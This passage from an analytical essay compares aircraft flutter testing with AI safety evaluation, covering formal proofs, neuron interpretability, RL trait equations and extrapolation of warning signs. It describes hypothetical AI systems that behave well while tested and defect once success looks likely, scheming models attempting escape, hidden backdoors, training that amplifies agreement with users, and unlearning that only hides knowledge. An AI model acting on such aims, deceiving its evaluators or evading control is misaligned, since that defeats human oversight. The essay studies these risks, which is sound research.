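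p·G > (1 − p)·L, or p > L/(G + L).

If L is nine times G, the threshold is 0.9. Testers could raise p in steps from 0.1 to 0.8, see perfect behaviour at every step, and then meet the first violation at 0.95. Smaller steps would not help much because nothing changes gradually below the threshold. More sessions at each step would not help much either, because later sessions would still differ from the tested ones in the value of p, which is the difference that matters.

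This illustrative example assumes a very consistent system. A system that misjudged its chances would sometimes act too early and reveal itself. The argument therefore depends on the system being patient and good at recognising a real opportunity, as well as having unintended aims.

### Proof instead of trials

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) conclude that developers of dangerous systems need something stronger than tests. They accept that a million miles of safe driving is evidence about the next million in the same conditions. But every such inference assumes that the test inputs resemble the real ones, and a system that detects the difference can make the inference fail. Someone could also plant a hidden behaviour that is mathematically hard to find in a model without knowing the trigger. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built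 in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

The proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs would affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it does not. The AI can remain opaque, since the verifier may need to check only its outputs. Flutter clearance has rough counterparts to all three parts: the equations for the structure and the air, the flutter rule with its speed margin, and the calculation that connects them.

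For an AI that deals with people, the first two parts are very hard to write. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the specification to hold for all of them, so that nobody has to predict what the person will do. A specification such as "never give harmful advice" is harder still, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about what counts as harm.

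Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a researcher at Anthropic, objected in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches the world. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the effort working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, adds that proofs work on fully specified rules, which physics, chemistry and biology do not supply. Even if they did, Dickson argues, accurate enough data would be very hard to get. Dickson therefore advises extreme scepticism about strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

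Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this. A world model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a million, this bound is 99 percent over 10,000 steps but only 37 percent over a million, so a system in constant use would need an extremely accurate model. They also argue that accurate enough models can exist, because an AI able to carry out elaborate dangerous plans must itself predict the world well, but this does not show that people could read and check such a model.

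Their better answer is that every method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model lets others examine them. Boeing's engineers could correct the B-52 flutter model because it contained explicit stiffness values that they could measure. However, they knew to measure them because results from a flight had differed from the model's predictions.

In more recent work, the specification remains the main difficulty. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, found that programs which translate ordinary language into formal rules usually get the grammar right but often get the meaning wrong, so a proof could give false assurance. In one of those studies, blocking most of an agent's unsafe actions did not reliably lead it to finish its task safely. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) adds the theoretical result that any sound proof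 system will fail on some sufficiently complex cases, however fast the computer. This seems the lesser problem, because a developer can decline to use a system whose safety nobody can prove.

### The software proofs of October 2026

Since 2024, proofs have become much easier to produce. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), researchers from Anthropic and the company Theorem describe how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026).

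The libraries already had fuzz tests, which are programs that feed a library many varied inputs and look for crashes. The researchers turned these tests into formal specifications. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that for 239 of them, Claude proved that the program would exit normally on any input under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not have covered them all. The Russian software news site OpenNET (2026) reports that during this work Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed.

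This example has all three parts of Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal. The world model is a mathematical description of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, the specification is that the program must not crash, and the verifier is the proof checker Rocq. The results support Dalrymple and colleagues' expectation that AI would make such proofs easier to produce, but do much less to answer Hatfield-Dodds and Dickson. Engineers designed the processor to follow written rules, and "does not crash" is about as clear as a specification can be.

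The proofs also concern code, not trained networks. A programmer writes a loop for a purpose, and a proof can use the fact that something stays true each time the loop runs. Nobody designed the parameters of a large network that way. Even if Claude proved that the software running a model never crashes, the model could still write harmful instructions or deceive its users.

Proofs may be more useful for securing the computers that contain a model. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends them partly because AI agents may try to exploit flaws in the systems they run on, though it accepts that proofs cannot remove every risk. In Shlegeris's model, such proofs would lower s, the chance that an attempt succeeds.

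Developers can also use proofs written by an AI they do not trust, because a separate program checks every step. The danger is then that the specification may be wrong. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) advises special care before letting AI write both specifications and proofs, and recommends that people review the specifications and test them, including by fuzzing. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the field but warns that formally verified systems can still have bugs. Even the best proofs therefore need some testing to show that they prove the right properties.

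### Studying models while they are weak

The best reply to the whole argument is that developers can study present models, which are too weak to defeat their tests, to learn how unintended aims arise and which methods remove them. Karnofsky supports this, and even suggests deliberately training models to deceive while they can do little damage. In 2022 Karnofsky could point to very few AI systems that seemed to deceive their supervisors. Researchers now have more cases to study, including the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

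Weak models may also give plenty of warning. Shlegeris would not be shocked if an early scheming model had only about a 1 percent chance of escaping per attempt, even from a fairly irresponsible company. At that rate, the model would need 69 attempts to have an even chance of escaping. A developer who noticed even a small share of the failures would know about the problem long before then.

This works only if the model makes attempts while it is weak. A model with better judgement would make fewer hopeless attempts, so a decline could mean that training had improved the model's aims or only its judgement. This is the Lance Armstrong problem again, and behaviour alone may not resolve it. The reply also depends on lessons from weak models remaining true of strong ones. Supporters of gradual development expect that by the time a failure could be catastrophic, developers will have recovered from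 many smaller ones in similar systems. A critic answers that failures may become steadily rarer while the worst of them suddenly becomes much larger.

Developers would also need to know when a model stops being weak, and have time to act on what they had learned. Karnofsky worries that by the time models with roughly human abilities exist, companies may already be copying them in large numbers and using them to build better ones. Even a clear warning might not stop them. Shlegeris thinks people working on AI safety underrate the possibility that developers will find their models obviously scheming and deploy them anyway, because they are reckless or their competitors are close behind.

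## Whether a learned system has anything a ground test could measure

Supporters of staged testing, aviation regulators and people who fear a hostile model all need evidence about untested conditions, but they disagree about where it could come from. A measurement taken inside a learned system would help all of them if it predicted how the system behaves under other conditions. The ground vibration test gives aircraft engineers such a measurement because they know which equation to put the results into.

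### How a few modes predict an untried speed

A large aircraft has thousands of points that can move, but engineers describe most of the motion with a few dozen modes. They write the displacement z of all the points as a sum:

z = φ₁x₁ + φ₂x₂ + … + φₙxₙ

Each φ is a mode's shape, a fixed list of how far every point moves. Each x is a single number, the strength of that mode at the moment. In still air the modes hardly disturb one another, so the structural half of the flutter equation splits into one short equation per mode. The air then couples them:

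xᵢ″ + 2ζᵢωᵢxᵢ′ + ωᵢ²xᵢ = −q·(Qᵢ₁x₁ + Qᵢ₂x₂ + … + Qᵢₙxₙ)

The ground test supplies the frequencies ω, the shapes φ and the fractions of critical damping ζ. The numbers Q come from an aerodynamic calculation that uses the shapes. Only the dynamic pressure q remains, and an analyst can set it to any value, including one no aircraft has reached.

The two-mode wing has this form, with no damping. Suppose the ground test gives ω₁² = 4 and ω₂² = 9, but nobody trusts the calculated air forces. A crew flies at q = 1.5 and finds that the two values of ω² have moved to 4.5 and 8.5. Putting the first of these into the earlier frequency equation gives

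(4 − 4.5)(9 − 4.5) + 1.5²·ab = 0,

so ab = 1, and flutter starts at q = 2.5. The crew has found the flutter speed while flying at 77 percent of it. Damping would have been no help here, because in this example it stays at zero until flutter begins.

Lind and Brenner (1997), in *Robust Flutter Margins of an F/A-18 Aircraft from Aeroelastic Flight Data*, did something similar with a real fighter at NASA. Their model had 28 structural modes and 6 for the motion of the aircraft as a whole. They compared it with 260 sets of data from more than 30 flights, in which devices on the wingtips shook the aircraft at 3 to 35 cycles a second. To account for all the data, they had to let the model's frequencies vary by about 5 percent and its damping by about 15 percent. They then calculated the lowest dynamic pressure at which any version of the model within those ranges would flutter. This pressure was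 closer to the flight envelope than the one from the traditional calculation.

Errors of only 5 percent in the measured frequencies can use up the whole 15 percent margin on flutter speed. If the two-mode wing's bending frequency is 5 percent higher than measured and its torsion frequency 5 percent lower, flutter starts at q = 1.86, a speed 14 percent lower than the one calculated from the measured frequencies.

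A ground test has other limits besides the missing airflow. The shaking is gentle, and a parked aircraft's wings carry no lift, but in a hard turn they bend under several times the aircraft's weight. Where such loads affect stability, the FAA wants manufacturers to show freedom from flutter in every manoeuvre the aircraft may perform. It lets them treat free play in a hinge as a change in stiffness, so they can calculate how much the hinge may wear before it needs replacing. Engineers can often cope with an imperfect measurement in this way, because they can use the equation to work out how much an error would matter.

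### Neurons as candidates

A language model processes text in pieces called tokens. For each token it carries a long list of numbers, the residual stream, through its layers, and every layer adds something to the list. Much of the adding is done by neurons. A neuron calculates one number, its activation, from the current list. As Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, explain, it then adds a fixed list of its own, w, multiplied by that activation. Together, the neurons in a layer add

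a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + aₙwₙ.

This looks like the sum of modes, with w as the shape and the activation a as the strength. Researchers who study neurons do not make this comparison. It is weak in that a mode's strength follows a short equation with a few constants, while a neuron's activation depends on everything the earlier layers have done to the text.

Until recently, most researchers doubted that single neurons were worth measuring. One neuron in the image model InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Researchers therefore trained a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder, to separate the concepts, and studied that network instead.

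In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had helped to find some of the original evidence, argued that the field had misread it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* also describes retraining InceptionV1 with ordinary architectural improvements. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, but at least 99 percent were easy to interpret in the new version.

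Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, where a pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. These figures come from preliminary audits and depend on what counts as one job. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and later also detected "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata considers this sensible growth, but someone who had labelled the neuron early in training would have predicted its later behaviour badly.

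Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Media Monitor*. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's workings.

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write a short description of what makes each neuron in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B fire, then tested the descriptions on other text. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that fire the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. The agents also used the descriptions to write new text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

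The last neuron result comes closest to a ground test, because the description still held when the agents went beyond the range of the data. But predicting a neuron's activation is far from predicting what the whole model will do, and an engineer who could predict only how hard one point on a wing would shake could not clear the aircraft.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. In about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automatic description of what makes it fire does not mention John. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers, and the outputs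 kept roughly the same meaning across most of those layers. This is encouraging because a mode's shape is useful only if it means the same thing wherever the engineer uses it.

### How many neurons matter

Flutter analysis also depends on a small number of modes. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations for each token in the parts of the model they studied, and the model's error in predicting text rose by only 2.9 percent. A few modes therefore seem to account for most of the model's performance.

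inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9 percent rise. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number of them. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent between the smallest model and the largest, while the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The F/A-18 model had 34 modes in all.

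The comparison is a little unfair to the network. Keeping the error low on all kinds of text requires everything the model has learned, whereas a flutter engineer cares about one kind of failure, which may involve only two or three modes. A particular behaviour might also depend on few neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the circuits behind a model's outputs were as sparse when traced through neurons as when traced through the features of sparse autoencoders. However, flutter engineers know which modes to watch before the aircraft flies. To choose the right few neurons, a developer would need to know in advance which behaviour to worry about and which neurons would produce it in a new situation.

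### Pushing on a model

Shakers tell engineers more than sensors alone could, because the engineers know the force they applied. The closest equivalent in a language model is to add something to its residual stream and see how the output changes. If h is the stream at some layer, w a chosen direction and α a small number, then

output(h + αw) ≈ output(h) + α·J·w,

where J is the table of the output's sensitivities to each number in h. On a wing that behaves linearly, the equivalent table is the same for every small push at a given speed. In a network, J generally changes with every text, so a measurement on one prompt need not hold for the next.

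Larger pushes still have useful effects. Researchers call this method steering, and usually find the direction w by training or by comparing examples. Shone and Dunlap instead used fixed lists of individual neurons, chosen by what activates them and what they add. The lists steered open models about as well as directions found by training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples.

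Shone and Dunlap also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had put into models, by comparing each neuron before and after that training. They examined models from which other researchers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the removal methods they tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead. A developer who relied on the models' lower test scores would have expected the knowledge to stay gone, but the models' internals gave reason to doubt this.

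That is a success for internal measurement, but a limited one, because it can show that a behaviour is possible but not how often it will occur. Similarly, a flutter engineer might learn that a mode exists but not the speed at which it becomes unstable.

Other researchers disturb the training data instead of the activations. In 2025 Baker, Wang, Hoogland and Murfet measured what they call susceptibilities, a term from physics for how strongly a material responds to a weak field. They took a language model with about 3 million parameters and asked how each part of it would respond if the training data contained slightly more of one kind of text, such as computer code. They did not retrain the model. They sampled many sets of parameters close to the trained ones and used the relation

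χ ∝ −Cov(φ, ΔL).

Here φ describes the state of one part of the model, and ΔL is the model's error on the altered data minus its error on the original data. The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. If φ tends to be high where the altered data give a lower error, χ is positive, and adding a little more of that data should raise φ.

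Parts of the model with similar functions had similar susceptibilities, so the method could pick out, for example, the parts that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. It resembles a vibration test more closely than steering does, because it applies a known small disturbance and produces a table of responses that reveals structure. But the relation holds only for small changes in the data, and sorting the parts of a tiny model by function does not yet predict what a large model will do in new situations.

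### When the reading and the behaviour part

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) tracked a trait passed through training from each generation of language models to the next, over ten generations. At each generation, a keyword screen counted how many answers showed the trait, and a probe measured how strongly it appeared in the model's activations.

| | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|
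| Answers showing the trait | 56% | 21% |
| Probe at layer 24, as a share of the first teacher's value | about 75% | 58% |

The probe stayed positive on every prompt, which correctly indicated that the trait was still there, but it was a poor guide to how often the trait appeared. Someone who had calibrated it at the first generation, and assumed that behaviour would fall in proportion to its reading, would have predicted the trait in about 43 percent of answers at the tenth generation, twice the true figure.

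An aircraft engineer would not be surprised that two measurements can fall at different rates. Frequency and damping do not change together in the two-mode wing either, but the flutter equation specifies how each depends on airspeed. Nobody has an equation that would have let the researchers predict how much of an internal trait ends up in a model's answers.

### An equation for training

Reinforcement learning may be a more promising place to look for such equations, because the developer repeats the same kind of step thousands of times. In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues proposed a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*. Its main quantity is how often a model shows a trait, and it quantifies the training pressures that raise or lower that frequency. The team, which also included people from OpenAI, Anthropic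 and Redwood Research, checked the framework on several training pipelines and models.

The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work on every task, such as working out what will earn reward. For example, if a developer spends 1,000 training steps on one task, a trick that works only on that task can be reinforced at every step. If the developer spreads those steps evenly over 100 tasks, each such trick can be reinforced at only 10 steps, while a general strategy can still be reinforced at all 1,000.

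*Physics of RL* makes the same prediction with a toy model. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to win, and the boundary is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. If real models followed such a line, a developer could measure it in small training runs and extrapolate it to a large one, much as flutter engineers extrapolate a calculation to a higher speed.

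A separate paper contains an equation simple enough to work through. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that traits in training obey the Price equation, which biologists use for natural selection:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω·Δs]

The score s measures how much of a trait an answer shows, and T is the average of s over the model's answers. The weight ω is the probability of an answer after a training step divided by its probability before it. E stands for an average, and Δs is any change in the score of the same answer. For a trait that anyone can read from the answer alone, Δs is zero.

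Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and a training step makes each of these 10 percent more likely and each of the others 10 percent less likely. The covariance is 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5, or 0.05, so agreement rises from 50 to 55 percent. This can happen without anyone rewarding agreement itself, as long as the answers that earn reward also tend to agree with the user.

Soubki and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic questions that included a hint from the user, and rewarded only correct answers. They then measured how strongly wrong hints influenced its answers on 512 held-out questions. When at least half of the training hints had been correct, the model ended up following almost every wrong hint. The equation closely matched the rise in the hints' influence.

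The equation was almost bound to hold, apart from sampling error, because it follows from the definitions. The researchers needed the model as it was after the step to calculate ω. The equation therefore accounts for a change only after it has happened, whereas a ground test has to provide information about a flight beforehand.

A forecast would need to replace ω with something known beforehand. The simplest assumption is that each step raises an answer's probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average. If answers with the trait earn g more reward than answers without it, and η is the size of the step, then

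ΔT = η·g·T·(1 − T).

With ηg at 0.1, a trait that starts in 1 percent of answers would reach half of them in just under 50 steps. A developer could test that forecast. It would fail if g changed during training or if learning one answer altered the chances of others, as it usually does in a neural network. The rule also can't forecast entirely new behaviour, because a trait that starts at exactly zero never grows under it.

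Soubki and colleagues point out another problem with internal traits. Training can rotate the direction in which a model represents something, so the old measurement may no longer measure the same trait. They avoided this by freezing the layers up to the one they measured and training only the later ones. An aircraft's mode shapes also change when engineers modify it, and the engineers then repeat the ground test. Before repeating a measurement, a model's developer may have to check whether what they measured last time still exists.

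Results can also differ between models. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and taught them that the grader wanted one thing and another authority wanted something else. The later versions sided more with the grader. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on the open model Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Both results may be correct, since the two models were trained differently. If so, a developer would have to know which differences mattered before using one model's result to predict another's.

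### What would settle it

None of this work shows that an internal measurement can predict how often a large model will do something harmful in conditions unlike those of the measurement. The neuron descriptions come closest, but they predict only the activity of neurons. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether the Goodfire results apply to those companies' models. The post also notes that much of the original reason for looking inside models was to anticipate what they would do in unexpected situations.

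A fair experiment could use three teams. The first would measure the internals of a frozen model while it handled short, ordinary requests. It would then publish a predicted rate for a particular behaviour, such as hiding a mistake, in long, tool-using tasks that nobody had yet run, with an error range like Lind and Brenner's 5 and 15 percent. The second team would run the tasks. The third would try to predict the same rate from the model's answers to the short requests alone, because the internal measurements are worth making only if they give a more accurate prediction.

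The teams would have to repeat this on several models, including some that other researchers had secretly trained to misbehave under rare conditions. If the internal predictions were consistently accurate within their stated ranges, developers would have something like a ground test, even if they understood only a small part of each model. If the predictions were no better than the third team's, developers would have to run a model under each new condition to find out how it behaves.

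Some researchers are moving towards practical tests of this kind. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to understand networks completely to work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the reasoning it does write may reveal less of what it is doing.

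## Whether danger shows before it arrives

A developer who cannot predict a model's behaviour from its internals has to expand the model's use in steps and watch for signs of trouble. Flight crews test for flutter the same way, which works only if damping falls early enough for someone to notice before flutter becomes dangerous. No law of physics guarantees that it will. Engineers learned how much warning to expect through decades of trials, some of which ended in crashes.

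### Von Schlippe's curve

Before 1935, pilots flew a new aircraft to its top speed to see whether it held together. In 1935 a German engineer, von Schlippe, tried to find the flutter speed without reaching it. According to Kehoe, von Schlippe shook the aircraft at a resonant frequency with a rotating unbalanced weight, measured the size of the response and repeated this at increasing speeds.

The size of the response indicates the damping. At resonance the force has only the damping to overcome, so

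X = P/(c·ω),

where X is the amplitude, P the strength of the force, c the damping and ω the frequency. If the damping halves, the amplitude doubles, and as the damping approaches zero the amplitude grows without limit.

However, the curve rises steeply only near the end. Suppose damping falls in a straight line from its value at 100 miles an hour to zero at 300. The amplitude has only doubled by 200 miles an hour, but it is ten times its starting value at 280 and twenty times at 290, so most of the visible warning comes in the last tenth of the speed range.

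German crews used the method successfully on several aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers Ju 90 airliner fluttered and crashed during its flight tests. Kehoe names poor equipment for shaking, measuring and recording as the probable causes. The damping may well have been falling in the usual way without the crew being able to detect it.

American engineers tried the method in the 1940s on a Martin flying boat and on the Cessna AT-8, a twin-engined trainer. At Wright Field in November 1941 they plotted the AT-8's amplitude at each speed against its amplitude at 100 miles an hour. The crew had a working method and a rising curve, but Kehoe judges from the plot that the aircraft very narrowly escaped destructive flutter.

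### Gradual and sudden onset

Later tests show that the method can work well when damping falls slowly. When the Air Force fitted a KC-135 with winglets, which are upturned wingtips, two modes at 2.6 and 3.0 cycles a second began to couple as speed rose. Their damping fell steadily from one test point to the next until the engineers decided it was no longer safe to continue. Kehoe credits the good warning mainly to this gradual decline.

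An F-16 carrying missiles, bombs and external fuel tanks provided rarer evidence. With that load, the aircraft develops a limit cycle oscillation, a vibration that stops growing at a certain size, so a pilot could safely fly to the speed at which damping reached zero. Engineers drew a straight line through the damping measured at lower speeds, and it crossed zero close to the speed at which the oscillation began.

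Most test programmes can't check their extrapolations in this way because they stop well short of flutter. A safe flight shows that the aircraft was stable at the speeds it flew, but not that its predicted flutter speed was right.

Kehoe considered flutter trials still hazardous in 1995, for three reasons. A crew has to fly close to the flutter speed to detect approaching instability. Damping measured at lower speeds does not extrapolate accurately to higher ones. And an aircraft can go from stable to unstable within a few knots. Kehoe adds that the most critical moments come while the aircraft accelerates between test points. During those moments, engineers watched traces on a chart and relied on experience, without calculating damping.

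The two-mode wing shows how flutter can set in suddenly. The earlier version had no damping. Adding a term 0.08·x′ to each of its two equations gives both modes a damping coefficient g of roughly 0.03. Both vibrations then die out at a rate of 0.04, which stays constant as the dynamic pressure q rises, until the two frequencies meet at q = 2.5. The damping of one mode then starts to fall and reaches zero at q = 2.508. This decline takes up less than 0.2 percent of the speed range, which is less than one knot for an aircraft that flutters at 400 knots.

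Real wings usually give more warning than this, because the air adds damping that changes with speed. But the example shows that constant damping does not prove a wing is safe. The gap between the two frequencies was changing even while the damping stayed the same.

### A better quantity to watch

In 1964 Zimmerman and Weissenburger proposed a flutter margin that uses both the frequencies and the damping. Let ω₁ and ω₂ be the measured frequencies of the two modes at some speed, and β₁ and β₂ their growth rates, which are negative while the vibrations die out. The margin is

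F = [(ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + (β₂² − β₁²)/2]² + 4β₁β₂·[(ω₂² + ω₁²)/2 + 2((β₂ + β₁)/2)²] − [((β₂ − β₁)/(β₂ + β₁))·(ω₂² − ω₁²)/2 + 2((β₂ + β₁)/2)²]²

The formula comes from a standard stability test for equations of this type. F is positive while both vibrations die out, and it is zero when either growth rate reaches zero. Under some simplifying assumptions about the air forces, F also follows a simple curve as the dynamic pressure rises:

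F = f₀ + f₁q + f₂q²

Three test points determine the three constants, and the engineer can then calculate where F reaches zero. For the damped two-mode wing, the formula reduces to F = 6.29 − q².

| Dynamic pressure q | Share of flutter speed | Rate of decay, both modes | Margin F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.04 | 6.29 |
| 1.5 | 77% | 0.04 | 4.04 |
| 2.0 | 89% | 0.04 | 2.29 |
| 2.4 | 98% | 0.04 | 0.53 |
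| 2.508 | 100% | 0 in one mode | 0 |

At 77 percent of the flutter speed, the damping has not changed, but the margin has fallen by more than a third. The margin is also less sensitive to errors in measured damping. If an engineer at q = 1.5 misread the damping of one mode as half its true value, the calculated margin would be only about 11 percent too low.

This advantage depends on knowing that flutter comes from two particular modes joining. Other researchers later extended the method to one and three modes, but the engineer still has to choose the right version for the aircraft.

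### A wing built to break

NASA tested such methods by flying a small wing until flutter destroyed it. The Aerostructures Test Wing had a span of 18 inches, weighed 2.66 pounds and carried a hollow boom at its tip. It was made of fibreglass, foam and carbon fibre and had no metal structure. An F-15 carried it on a fixture under the fuselage, and patches on the wing's skin shook it at 5 to 35 cycles a second.

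The wing made four flights and went through 21 test points, from Mach 0.50 to Mach 0.83. On the last flight, at Mach 0.83 and 10,000 feet, it fluttered and broke up at an equivalent airspeed of about 460 knots. Its damping showed no trend towards instability until about 350 knots, 76 percent of that speed. The two frequencies did not seem to converge until almost the end.

Lind (2003), in *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter Prediction Methods*, used the flight data to compare five ways of predicting the flutter speed:

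- Damping extrapolation fits a curve to the measured damping and finds where it reaches zero.
- The envelope function measures how quickly the whole response fades, without separating the modes.
- The Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin follows F instead of the damping.
- The ARMA method fits a statistical model to the wing's response to turbulence and calculates a similar margin from it.
- The flutterometer applies the method that Lind and Brenner used on the F/A-18, and reports the lowest flutter speed that a calculated model allows once its uncertainty covers the measurements.

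In one comparison, each method used data from a single Mach number at three altitudes. The predictions are true airspeeds in feet per second, and a dash means the method gave an impossible answer, such as a negative speed.

| Mach | Damping | Envelope | Zimmerman–Weissenburger | ARMA | Flutterometer | Reference speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 664 | 732 | – | 591 | 652 | 660 |
| 0.60 | 657 | 696 | – | 715 | 697 | 705 |
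| 0.65 | – | – | – | 2,867 | 741 | 749 |
| 0.70 | 780 | – | – | 751 | 782 | 791 |
| 0.75 | – | 837 | 843 | 806 | 821 | 832 |
| 0.80 | 882 | 884 | 870 | 886 | 852 | 871 |

The four methods that used only flight data did badly at low speeds. At Mach 0.65 three of them failed altogether, and the fourth predicted a flutter speed almost four times too high. By Mach 0.80 all four were within 2 percent, and the Zimmerman–Weissenburger margin was off by one foot per second. The other three predicted flutter speeds 11 to 15 feet per second too high, which is the dangerous direction.

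The flutterometer's predictions were 1 to 2 percent too low at every Mach number. In a second comparison, which used the data from all speeds together, its prediction fell slightly after the first test point and then stayed the same. The other methods gave scattered predictions below 350 knots but converged on 460 knots at higher test speeds. The flutterometer kept its original model and adjusted only the uncertainty around it, so its prediction did not converge.

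These results favour the flutterometer a little too much. The wing fluttered only once, near Mach 0.8, so the reference speeds in the other rows come partly from the model. The flutterometer also starts from a model, and Lind had helped to develop it. The tests used only one very small wing, whose calculated flutter speed was sensitive to slight changes in mass.

The failures at low speed are harder to dispute. The bending mode responded so weakly at some test points that only 15 of the 21 gave a usable damping value. Each curve needed three good points, but at low speeds there were often only two. Even perfect data would not have helped damping extrapolation much, because the damping had not yet begun to fall.

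Lind suggests starting a trial with the flutterometer and relying more on the flight data as the aircraft nears the predicted flutter speed. The flutterometer's model gives a cautious estimate before the data show any trend, after which the data give a more accurate one. Like a crew without a flutterometer, a developer of learned systems who has only data has no cautious estimate to use before a trend appears.

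### Getting the sign right

Near flutter, engineers mainly want to know whether the damping is still positive, but small damping values are hard to measure. *Physics-constrained identification of near-flutter aeroelastic damping from finite records* (Méndez, 2026) shows that these measurements can be badly wrong even in a simulation. Méndez simulated the vibration of a wing section at 85 percent of the speed of sound, with 50, 100 or 200 time steps per vibration period.

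| Steps per period | Growth rate per second | Frequency in cycles per second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | −0.0042 | 12.944 |
| 100 | +0.0035 | 12.979 |
| 200 | +0.0028 | 12.988 |

The coarsest calculation wrongly showed the growing vibration as dying out. The calculated frequency was only 0.34 percent off, so an engineer who checked only the frequency would have trusted the result.

Frequency is easier to estimate than growth rate because a small frequency error puts the calculated vibration further out of step every cycle, until the mismatch is obvious. Weak growth is much harder to detect. At the growth rate from the finest calculation, the amplitude rises only about 1.3 percent over 60 cycles, which a little noise can hide.

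Méndez then used the frequency to help with the damping. A series of simulations at different speeds showed that near flutter the two change together, along the line

ω = ω_f + 3.754·σ,

where σ is the growth rate and ω_f the frequency at which flutter begins. The frequency moves almost four times as far as the growth rate, so a well-measured frequency also fixes the growth rate. In one case, about 0.2 percent from the flutter speed and with moderate noise, an analyst needed 15 cycles of vibration to get the sign right 95 percent of the time. With the constraint, 5 cycles were enough. For a mode at three cycles a second, that would cut the wait from five seconds to less than two.

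If an analyst uses a constraint line with the wrong slope, the estimate shifts, and a large enough error in the slope reverses the estimate's sign.

Measuring damping is hard on the ground too. Dessena, Pontillo and colleagues (2025), in *Damping Identification Sensitivity in Flutter Speed Estimation*, analysed one set of vibration tests on a model wing with three different methods. Two of the methods predicted flutter speeds that differed from the third's by up to 3 percent and up to 5 percent, respectively. A 5 percent error would use up a third of the margin the flutter rule requires.

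### Why counting failures gives no warning

A developer with no equivalent of damping to measure can still count failures. The 3/n rule for sessions also applies to hours. After n hours without a failure, the developer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour.

Testing alone takes too long to demonstrate very low failure rates. Aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion hours, and showing that would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, and separately Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, made this point about flight software. Littlewood and Strigini added that someone who knows only that a program has run for a given time without failing should give it only about an even chance of running that long again without failing.

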